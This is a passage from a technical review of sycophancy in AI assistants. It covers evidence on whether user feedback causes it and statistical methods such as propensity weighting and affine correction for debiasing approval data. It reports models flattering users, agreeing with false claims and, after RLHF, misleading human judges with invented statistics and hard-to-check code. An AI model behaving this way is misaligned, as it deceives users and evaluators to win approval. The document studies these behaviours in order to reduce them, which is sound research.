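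After the training, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on one of them, so the training had not simply damaged them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so the warmth seems to be responsible.

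It is less clear why a change of style should affect facts. In human writing, warmth often goes with softening bad news and avoiding disagreement, and a model trained to sound warm may pick up these habits too. The experiment trained for warmth directly, using imitation rather than user feedback. Han and colleagues got their more cheerful tone in a different way, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result weakens the argument that rewarding heart reactions changes only an assistant's manner.

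### Evidence for other causes

The strongest evidence against blaming human preferences for sycophancy comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. They sorted users' claims by validity, using a language model that matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a test set. Then, in three collections of human choices between paired replies, they calculated a gap: the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

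| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gaps are small, and much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A reward model that learned only this preference would learn to confirm true statements.

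Small gaps may still be harmful. Among Chatbot Arena pairs in which one reply was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time, which is close to the 62% that produced the large change in the example above. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 59% includes many cases in which the user's claim was valid. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn to reward agreement from cases in which the user was right, and then also reward it when the user is wrong. They didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't test whether this happens.

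Researchers have found sources of sycophancy that involve no human reactions. In one experiment, a language model graded replies for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and researchers trained a small model on the grades. The small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the grading rules favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble; randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

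Information about the user had a larger effect, without any training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini, whereas a profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and questions were artificial, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But they do support a second possible explanation for the GPT‑4o case, since that update also changed how ChatGPT used memory. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

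Much sycophancy also appears before a model learns from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image in personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. After learning to imitate good answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training.

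One of the largest later increases came from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, which doesn't use preferences either. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions in 81.8% of cases after preference training and in 93.5% after this further stage.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also compared 13 successive copies from five families of models. They found that dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models with only pretraining but present in every copy trained further. Yang and colleagues found that even pretrained models gave in at rates of 59% to 78%. The two studies measured the behavior differently, and pretrained models are awkward to test because they often continue the text instead of answering. Still, both found sycophancy in models that had not yet had preference training.

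This is a good reason to doubt that human approval is the main source of sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about product reactions, because the open models learned from published pairs of replies and not from thumbs ratings in a live service. It is also compatible with the amplification theorem, in which p comes from earlier training and the reward then moves it up or down. OpenAI could have started with a model that was already somewhat sycophantic, as GG apparently was, and made it worse.

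### Users compared with paid annotators

There are good theoretical reasons to expect training on users' reactions to produce more sycophancy than training on annotators' choices. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With user feedback, the rater is the person in the conversation, who may already have revealed a belief, a mood or a weakness.

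Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are more likely to share the mistake in it. An annotator who understands percentages has no reason to favor the reply that congratulates the shopkeeper. In a product, every reaction comes from someone who took part in the conversation, so if the conjecture is right, the bias should be strongest there.

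Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data offer a partial test of the conjecture that people favor agreement most when the claim is their own. The overall gap was slightly smaller for Chatbot Arena's visitors, who wrote their own prompts, than for the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, which counts against the conjecture. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. This pattern fits the conjecture, though the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which might explain it.

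Annotators also have a practical advantage over users, because a developer can tell them what to look for. The advantage disappears if the instructions favor engagement, as Meta's did. Developers can filter feedback from either group. Before training on annotators' choices, the team behind Meta's AI characters removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or emojis.

On this evidence, thumbs probably contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but how much is unknown. The experiment with hearts shows that a reward built from reactions can change an assistant's manner at a weight of only 0.1, and can produce behavior nobody wanted. So far, only theory and indirect comparisons suggest whether thumbs are worse than annotators' choices. A developer could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same conversations, one with users' reactions and the other with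 annotators' judgments, and counting how often each copy agreed with a false claim.

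## When is the effect of presentation a bias, and when a preference?

Before correcting users' feedback, a developer has to decide what the feedback should have measured. Suppose that laying an answer out as a list raises its thumbs-up rate by ten percentage points. If people who read carefully would also approve the list four points more often, because it is easier to use, only the other six points are bias:

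bias = effect on the feedback − effect on the target

Whether the effect of presentation is a bias or a preference depends on what the developer wants the feedback to measure. If presentation raises a rating by ten points partly because it saves the reader time, subtracting all ten points gives that saved time no value.

### One answer and three targets

Someone with anaemia asks an assistant how to take prescribed iron tablets. The assistant replies with a list of five short points that takes fifteen seconds to read. Four are right, but the fifth is slightly wrong because it recommends taking the tablets with tea, which reduces iron absorption. The user presses thumbs up. If another assistant had given the same advice in three dense paragraphs, but with a correct warning about tea, the user would have skimmed them and pressed nothing.

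If the target is what the user prefers on reflection, the thumbs-up is hardly biased. The user could read the list five times without learning how tea affects iron and still like the list. There is a good case for this target, since an assistant is supposed to serve its users and many requests, such as one for a birthday message, have no right answer.

If the target is correctness, the thumbs-up is a false positive. Layout doesn't affect whether tea interferes with iron, so all ten points that a list adds count as bias. But under this target, a clear list also scores no higher than a muddled paragraph when both are right, which is hard to defend.

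How well the list serves the user in the long run depends on whether they take the tablets with tea. Someone who does so for three months may recover more slowly. Someone who never drinks tea loses nothing, and may do better with the list because they read the advice to continue the tablets after the tiredness has gone.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a longer-term target in personal advice. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Replying that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies would not record that delay.

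### Layout, confidence and warmth

A list that saves each reader thirty seconds saves a million readers more than 8,000 hours. It may also help more of them reach the last point, which is often a warning. A correction that compares replies as if their layouts were identical removes the bias, but it also ignores these real benefits.

However, a list can hide a gap in reasoning. Take three bullet points: the user is often tired; low iron causes tiredness; the user should start an iron supplement. None of these shows that the user's iron is low, and poor sleep would also explain the tiredness. A paragraph would probably need a "so" before the recommendation, which a reader might question, but bullet points can omit it. If a careful reader would notice the gap, the approval gained by hiding it is bias, even when the target is preference.

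People's tendency to choose a list over the same content in prose could be a bias or a preference. To separate the two, a researcher could give people one text as a list and as prose, with and without a deliberate omission, and record how quickly they find what they need and how often they notice the omission. The time saved by the list would measure part of its value, and any drop in how often people notice the omission would measure its harm.

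Confident wording makes a claim of its own, about how likely the answer is to be right. An assistant is calibrated if the answers it calls 90% certain are right 90% of the time, and in that case its confidence helps the reader decide what to check. If a correction cancelled the whole effect of confidence, the assistant would have no reason to distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing. Raw approval is no better, because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. A score that avoids both problems is

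score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An assistant that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 if it states 60%, and 0.60 if it states 100%, so overclaiming lowers its score. But to calculate the score, the developer has to know which answers were right, and a thumbs-up doesn't reveal that.

Warmth is harder to classify because some people come to an assistant partly for it. A kind tone doesn't make correct advice any less correct, and someone frightened by a diagnosis may need reassurance as much as dosage instructions. But there is no clear line between warmth and endorsement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* linked positive perceptions of the assistant with one component of sycophancy, excitement, but not with another, obsequiousness. It also found that sycophancy overlapped with empathy, so penalizing everything that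 sounds sycophantic would probably make an assistant colder too.

### What users think of sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the usual methods of measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. None of these methods measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for such results.

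Studies that did ask users have produced mixed results. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about a thousand people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, with replies at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when replies became flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in personal relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most extreme flattery. This suggests that user feedback alone would discourage heavy flattery in most settings. But participants judged replies to scenarios that the researchers wrote with an AI model's help, and people may respond differently when the problem is their own.

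In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave objective advice.

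These people had tried the alternatives and could explain their choice, so inattention is unlikely to account for it. A correction aimed at users' considered preferences should probably leave much of this approval in place, though one aimed at their longer-term interests might not. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the affirming assistant rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with others.

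More sycophancy doesn't always seem to earn more approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Before some decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. By tiny margins, they rated the more sycophantic version less useful (0.07 points) and less enjoyable (0.03 points), and were less likely to want it again (1.5 percentage points).

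The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer. With the more sycophantic version, the convergence almost disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount the flattery they expect, so only unexpected flattery sways them. If so, the same amount of flattery does less harm to experienced users than to new ones.

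A less flattering assistant may not produce better results either. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised two emails using an assistant's feedback. People given the "objective" version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those given the mildly sycophantic version. Automatic grading showed no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. The emails were simple, though, and harder tasks might have shown a benefit.

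Some users notice sycophancy and work around it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum. Users described testing ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, comparing its answers with another model's, and telling it to challenge them. One user had learned to skip the compliments automatically. Another had abandoned a project after realizing that their confidence in it came from flattery.

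Others valued the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation. By a rough count based on word lists, 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behavior, and 10.0% was positive. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the figures are weak evidence about users who never discuss it.

Being aware of sycophancy may not protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the AI, but not its influence on whether they thought they were in the right in a conflict or meant to make amends. Many users don't notice sycophancy at all. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a highly sycophantic assistant led novices to rely on it too much and do poorly at debugging machine-learning programs, but most said they had not noticed its sycophancy.

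This limits the scope of Batzner and colleagues' criticism. Developers who want to know what users prefer should ask them. But if sycophancy counted only when users perceived it, the definition would leave out the most successful flattery, which users don't notice.

### Errors that careful reading can't reveal

Suppose a developer could remove every effect of haste, layout and tone, and recover exactly what users would approve after careful reading. Hurried users approve the iron list 70% of the time and the paragraphs 50%, but after careful reading the rates are 66% and 62%. The correction would cut the list's lead from 20 points to 4, and training would still favor the advice to drink tea. Reading the whole reply does not help users who cannot detect an error, and they are as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one (ε⁻ equals ε⁺).

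*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this problem, in which people judged the output of small models without enough time to check everything. The models had been trained with stand-ins for human approval as the reward. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

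The training reward for programs was passing the two easiest tests. For reading, it came from one of two reward models, fitted either to votes on Chatbot Arena or to people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a good deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
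|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models' answers had become harder to check. One model invented statistics to support a wrong answer. The programs became more tangled, so the judges relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because the judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

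These figures are a poor guide to ordinary training on annotators' choices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages to 482 tokens before giving them to the model. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The code gave the reward models no passages at all. When they reran the version based on Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the human study.

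A reward model that isn't given the passage can score how good an argument sounds but can't check it against the text. The user asking about iron tablets is in a similar position. Training on feedback from either favors persuasive answers because neither can identify the correct ones. Chandna and colleagues accept this general risk, and write that optimizing for user feedback has already misled people in real products. They object that careful developers give annotators and reward models enough information to judge. Developers can't do that for every user, though.

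### Feedback after the consequences are known

Users who can't check an answer when they receive it may still learn later whether it served them well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback at that point, or simulating the consequences when waiting is impractical. They reason that an immediate rating depends on the outcome the user expects, and an assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, a language model predicts the outcome of the user's decision without relying on the assistant's reply, and the evaluator rates the reply after seeing the prediction. The prediction may be wrong, but the assistant can't make it more favorable by exaggerating.

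They tested the idea with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, while the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. A large language model played the customer and chose the better conversation from each pair, either immediately after deciding what to buy or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on each kind of feedback.

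Two hundred people then used the trained assistants. Utility in this table is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

| Result with human users | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
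| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they were equally satisfied with both assistants, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer with only those first ratings could not have told the assistants apart, however carefully people had read the replies.

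The benefit carried over weakly to other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight feedback 0.667.

Hindsight helps most when the outcome clearly reveals a false claim. Shopping suits this method unusually well because the customer soon finds out whether the television has 8K resolution. Hindsight helps least when many causes contribute to the outcome. A blood test can show that the anaemia patient's iron is still low, but not that tea is the reason, and the patient may blame the tablets. A simulator could make the connection only if it modelled tea's effect on iron, and the developer could then have used it to check the original answer.

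### Choosing a target

Correcting feedback only to recover what users prefer won't reliably reduce sycophancy, because some users will prefer the flattering reply even after reading carefully, and others can't tell what is wrong with it.

The most defensible choice is to put correctness first wherever a question has a right answer, and to use considered preference to choose between equally correct replies. The iron list should then get no credit for its advice about tea, but still get credit for being easy to read. Judging the advice requires evidence other than users' reactions, such as from a pharmacist or a reliable reference.

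For personal advice, where there may be no right answer, users' longer-term interest is a better guide than their immediate approval. It is also the target most open to abuse, because a developer who overrules what users say they want has to decide what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose an optional mode with stated aims, in which the assistant explains its disagreements and the user can overrule it. They accept that defaults and labels would still steer people. For tasks such as coding and summarizing, they would keep immediate preference as the target, which seems to trust it too much. The students in Wen and colleagues' study approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, and people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the original, so they can't easily check it.

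Measuring longer-term interest would also require following users for days or weeks. Anderson and colleagues want those follow-ups to be voluntary, to protect privacy. But people who agree may differ from those who don't, so the developer would again have to account for who responds.

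## What can propensity weighting correct, and what can it not?

Some replies draw far more reactions than others of the same quality. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the standard remedy in search research, gives more weight to approvals where satisfied users are less likely to react. If only one satisfied user in five reacts, each approval counts as five. This corrects for satisfied users who stay silent, but not for undeserved approval, which is what flattery produces.

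### Correcting for unequal reactions

Let γ be the chance that a reply is correct, which takes the place of relevance in the search models. Let θ be the reply's propensity, here the chance that a user reads it and is willing to pass judgment. Suppose for now that users who pass judgment approve every correct reply and no incorrect one. If Y is 1 when the log contains an approval and 0 when it doesn't, then

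P(Y = 1) = θ · γ

average of Y/θ = (θ · γ)/θ = γ

The second line proves that IPS is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) proves the same for whole rankings.

In the earlier copying example, users copied 24% of factual answers and 0.6% of conversational replies, though they were equally satisfied with both. Dividing each rate by its propensity (40% and 1%) gives 60% for both.

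The proof depends on three conditions. First, the developer must know θ, and Joachims and colleagues point out that θ may depend only on things the developer can observe. If people react more often when they are in a good mood, and the log doesn't record mood, weighting can't correct for it. Second, every propensity must be above zero, because if nobody ever reacts to a kind of reply, there is no feedback to weight. Third, θ must be the only distortion, so people must approve a reply only when it is right.

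IPS works without negative feedback, which suits chat logs, where a user's silence is ambiguous. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) describes how to fit a classifier this way. If a good reply has a 0.2 chance of being approved (its propensity), each approved reply counts as five positive examples and minus four negative ones, while each unapproved reply counts as one negative example. On average, the minus four cancels out the negative examples that come from good replies users didn't approve.

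Joachims and colleagues tested IPS on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo dataset in which judges had rated the pages. As the number of clicks grew, a ranking system trained with IPS came close to performing as well as one trained on the judges' ratings. A system that ignored the bias hardly improved with more clicks.

They also tested it on a live search engine for scientific papers. For a week, they measured the propensities by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21. The smallest propensity was about 0.12, so no click counted as more than about eight clicks. They then mixed results from two ranking systems into one list and recorded which system's results users clicked more. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2018), in a summary with the same title, report that the system trained with IPS beat the one that ignored the bias on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on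 102.

### Adding false approvals

In the simulation, about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant pages, and IPS still worked. To see why, bring back ε⁺ and ε⁻, the chances that a user who passes judgment approves a right reply and a wrong one:

P(approval) = θ · [ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ)] = a · γ + b

where a = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and b = θε⁻. So b is the approval rate of a reply that is always wrong, and a is how much the rate rises if the reply is always right.

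Dividing by θ leaves (ε⁺ − ε⁻)γ + ε⁻. If ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the same for every reply, this value rises with γ, so the better reply still scores higher even though the value isn't γ itself. Joachims and colleagues' simulated users made false clicks at the same rate in every position, so these clicks did little harm. False approvals make the comparison unreliable when their rate depends on presentation.

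Here is an example with invented numbers, in which users can detect some errors but detect fewer of them when the reply flatters them:

| | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct (γ) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of drawing a judgment (θ) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of approval if right (ε⁺) | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of approval if wrong (ε⁻) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Approval rate in the log | 0.132 | 0.222 |
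| Approval rate divided by θ | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The flattering reply leads in the raw log partly because users judge it more often. IPS removes that advantage and narrows the gap, but still ranks the flattering reply first. If users had approved right and wrong flattering replies at the same rates as plain ones, IPS would have ranked the two correctly, with 0.66 for the plain reply and 0.42 for the flattering one.

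Wang and colleagues built their correction for reward models, and it estimates a separate propensity for each reply. But their equation has no term for false approvals, which amounts to setting b to zero.

### Why a better weight doesn't help

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no weight is enough, whether 1/θ or any other. Their proof requires only two search results at different ranks, and it also applies when the two results are replaced by a plain reply and a flattering one.

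Let the developer divide the plain reply's approval rate by some number ρ₁ and the flattering reply's by some number ρ₂, without knowing how often either is right. For the better reply always to score higher, the two scores must be equal whenever the replies are equally likely to be correct. Otherwise one style would start with a lead, and a slightly worse reply in that style would win. If x is the chance of being correct that they share, then for every x from 0 to 1

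ρ₂/ρ₁ = (a₂x + b₂)/(a₁x + b₁)

The left side is a single number, but the right side changes with x. In the example, a = 0.16 and b = 0.02 for the plain reply, and a = 0.105 and b = 0.18 for the flattering one. The ratio has to be 0.18/0.02, or 9, if both replies are always wrong, and 0.285/0.18, or about 1.6, if both are always right.

With a ratio of 1.6, the flattering reply in the table still ranks ahead of the plain one. Raising the ratio to 9 reverses the order, but it would also favor a plain reply that is right 10% of the time over a flattering one that is right 90% of the time. A developer can always find a weight that ranks one pair of replies correctly, but only by already knowing which is better.

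The theorem applies when the developer doesn't know which replies are right, the rate of false approval differs between presentations, and users approve right replies more often than wrong ones under each presentation. The one exception is when ε⁺₁/ε⁺₂ = ε⁻₁/ε⁻₂. The presentation then multiplies approval of right and wrong replies by the same factor, which a weight can cancel just as it cancels a propensity.

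Vardasbi and colleagues consider even coming close to this exception too unlikely to matter in practice, which may be too strong a claim for chat. Suppose confident wording raises approval of right answers from 60% to 70% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. This would fit the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that confident wording raises belief in both about equally. In relative terms, the increases are 17% and 25%, so dividing by 1.2 brings approval of the confident answers to 58% and 42%, close to the original 60% and 40%. The correction is useful even though the theorem rules out a perfect one. Flattery in the worked example is far from the exception, because it raises approval of right replies by about 6% but multiplies approval of wrong ones by six.

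Before this proof, Agarwal and colleagues had tried to correct for trust bias with weights, in the system they tested on Gmail. They multiplied 1/θ by ε⁺/(ε⁺ + ε⁻), which is the chance that a clicked result is relevant if half of the results users look at are relevant. In the worked example, this correctly ranks the plain reply (0.59) above the flattering one (0.45). But weights of this kind lower the score of every reply in a suspect style, including replies that deserve the approval they get. A flattering reply that was always right would score only 0.58, less than a plain reply that was wrong 30% of the time.

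### Subtracting before dividing

Vardasbi and colleagues' solution is affine correction, which subtracts the false approvals first:

estimate = average of (Y − b)/a = (a · γ + b − b)/a = γ

The formula gives exactly the right value for both replies, (0.132 − 0.02)/0.16 = 0.7 for the plain one and (0.222 − 0.18)/0.105 = 0.4 for the flattering one. If b is 0, it reduces to ordinary IPS.

Under IPS, a reply without an approval adds nothing to the estimate. Under affine correction, the subtraction makes each unapproved flattering reply contribute −0.18/0.105, or −1.7, while each approved one contributes 7.8. Flattering replies therefore raise the estimate only if users approve them often enough to offset the negative contributions.

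The developer also doesn't need to estimate θ, ε⁺ and ε⁻ separately, as Vardasbi and colleagues point out. The developer only needs to know how often users approve right replies in a given style (a + b) and how often they approve wrong ones (b). For flattering replies, these rates are 28.5% and 18%. It doesn't matter whether a user who withheld approval had noticed a mistake or hadn't read the reply.

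Affine correction did better than every form of IPS in simulations with more than a million clicks. The simulations were based on two sets of search data, with false-click rates modeled on Agarwal and colleagues' findings. When position bias was mild, affine correction came close to a system trained on the true relevance of each page. With few clicks, it did about as well as the alternatives or slightly worse.

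### When a and b are wrong

In these simulations, the method either received the true parameters or estimated them from clicks that followed the assumed model. Real users don't follow a formula so neatly, and small errors in b can do a lot of damage. If the developer uses b′ instead of b, the estimate settles at

γ + (b − b′)/a

If the developer sets b for the flattering reply at 0.15 instead of 0.18, its estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.69, almost level with the plain reply's 0.70. If the developer set b just below 0.1485, the flattering reply would be ahead again. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

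The damage depends on how the mistake arises. A developer who thinks users approve half of wrong flattering replies, when users actually approve 60%, would also set b at 0.15. But if the developer calculated a from the same belief, a would rise from 0.105 to 0.135 and the estimate would be 0.53. That is still a serious overestimate, but the replies stay in the right order.

Errors in *a* matter less if they are by the same factor for every style, because this scales all the estimates equally and preserves their order. In Vardasbi and colleagues' simulations, the correction worked well when *a* was underestimated, as long as *b* was accurate, but they caution that this needs more study.

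More persuasive flattery makes a smaller, and a smaller a magnifies any error in b. If users approved 90% of wrong flattering replies and 95% of right ones, a would be 0.015, and the same error of 0.03 in b would move the estimate by 2, which is impossible for a probability. If they approved both equally often, a would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. This happens with the anaemia patients who can't tell that the advice about tea is wrong, and no formula can recover correctness from their approval.

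If users approve wrong replies more often than right ones, a is negative, so each approval counts against the reply. The estimate would still be correct on average, but a developer would need very good evidence before training an assistant to avoid replies that its users approve.

### Variance and clipping

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any particular sample. Dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation along with the signal, and with n replies of one style the typical error of the affine estimate is

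√(p(1 − p)/n)/a

where p is the approval rate. With 1,000 replies of each style, the typical error is 0.07 for the plain replies and 0.13 for the flattering ones, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 is fairly safe. With 100 of each, the correction would put the flattering style ahead about a quarter of the time, even with perfect values of a and b. IPS would be steadier, with a typical error of only 0.04 for 1,000 flattering replies, but its estimates would cluster around 0.74.

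Real propensities are often much smaller than those in the example. If one reader in 1,000 judged the plain reply instead of one in five, IPS would need about 230 times as many replies to be equally precise. Each heart on that reply would then count as 1,000, so a few accidental taps could decide what the assistant learned about a rare kind of request.

The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. In the copying example, a threshold of 5% would make each copied conversational reply count for 20 instead of 100. The estimate of satisfaction with conversation would then be 12% instead of 60%, while the estimate for factual answers would stay correct. Clipping reduces the variance but restores some of the original bias against conversations that users rarely react to.

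This trade-off can be worthwhile. In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, IPS did worse than no correction when there were few clicks, and clipping helped. They also found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable but underestimating them could be harmful, so a developer who is unsure of θ should err on the high side. Oosterhuis notes that clipping is so common that researchers often use "unbiased" methods in a biased form.

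### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to reduce variance is to start from a prediction and use the feedback only to correct it. If g is a model's guess at the chance that a reply is right, the guess implies an approval rate of a · g + b. A doubly robust estimator compares this with the actual approvals and adds the weighted difference to the guess:

estimate = g + average of (Y − a · g − b)/w

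where w is the average of a over the ways in which the system presented the item, or the clipping threshold if that is larger. When the guess is good, the differences are small, so large weights do less harm.

Oosterhuis tested this on simulated searches that showed only five results at a time, chosen partly at random. The doubly robust estimator did better with a million displayed rankings than IPS with the subtraction for trust bias did with a billion. On the Yahoo data, for example, its rankings averaged 1.602 clicks on relevant results, against 1.590 for IPS and 1.628 for a system trained on the true labels. With 10,000 rankings or fewer, the doubly robust estimator sometimes did poorly because the guesses were bad.

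A thousandfold gain is unlikely to carry over to chat. An assistant usually presents a given reply in only one way, so w equals a. The guess then cancels out of the formula, as Oosterhuis notes, leaving ordinary affine correction. His other setting, which always showed the full list in a fixed order, is closer to chat, and IPS caught up there at around ten million rankings.

The guess does help when there is clipping. Suppose the developer clips w for the flattering reply at 0.21, twice its true a. If the true value is 0.4, clipped affine correction would give 0.2 on average. The doubly robust estimate would on average be halfway between the guess and the true value, so a guess of 0.5 would give 0.45. Oosterhuis proves that when a and b are right, the doubly robust estimate has no more bias or variance than the clipped one, as long as the guess is between zero and twice the true value.

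The name "doubly robust" can mislead, because the estimate still depends on a and b being correct. If they are, it is unbiased when, for each item, either the guess is accurate, or the developer knows how often the system showed the item in each position and clipping has no effect. When Oosterhuis replaced a and b with their averages across the five positions, as if position made no difference, every method performed much worse, although the doubly robust one stayed ahead of IPS. Treating flattering and plain replies as if they shared the same a and b would be a similar mistake.

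### Sorting replies without knowing a and b

Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, present a method that does not require a and b. The method uses the click rates of all the results that users are equally likely to examine. If relevant results get more clicks than irrelevant ones, these rates should form two clusters. It fits a curve to each cluster and calculates the chance that a given result belongs to the higher one.

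In simulations, this often did better than affine correction. The table shows some of the results under severe position bias, and a score of 1 means a perfect ranking. "Trees" and "network" are two types of ranking model, and the relevance labels were either yes-or-no or graded.

| Data, model and labels | No correction | Affine | Mixture-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, trees, yes-or-no | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.753 |
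| Microsoft, trees, yes-or-no | 0.396 | 0.337 | 0.420 |
| Yahoo, network, graded | 0.707 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Microsoft, network, graded | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.439 |

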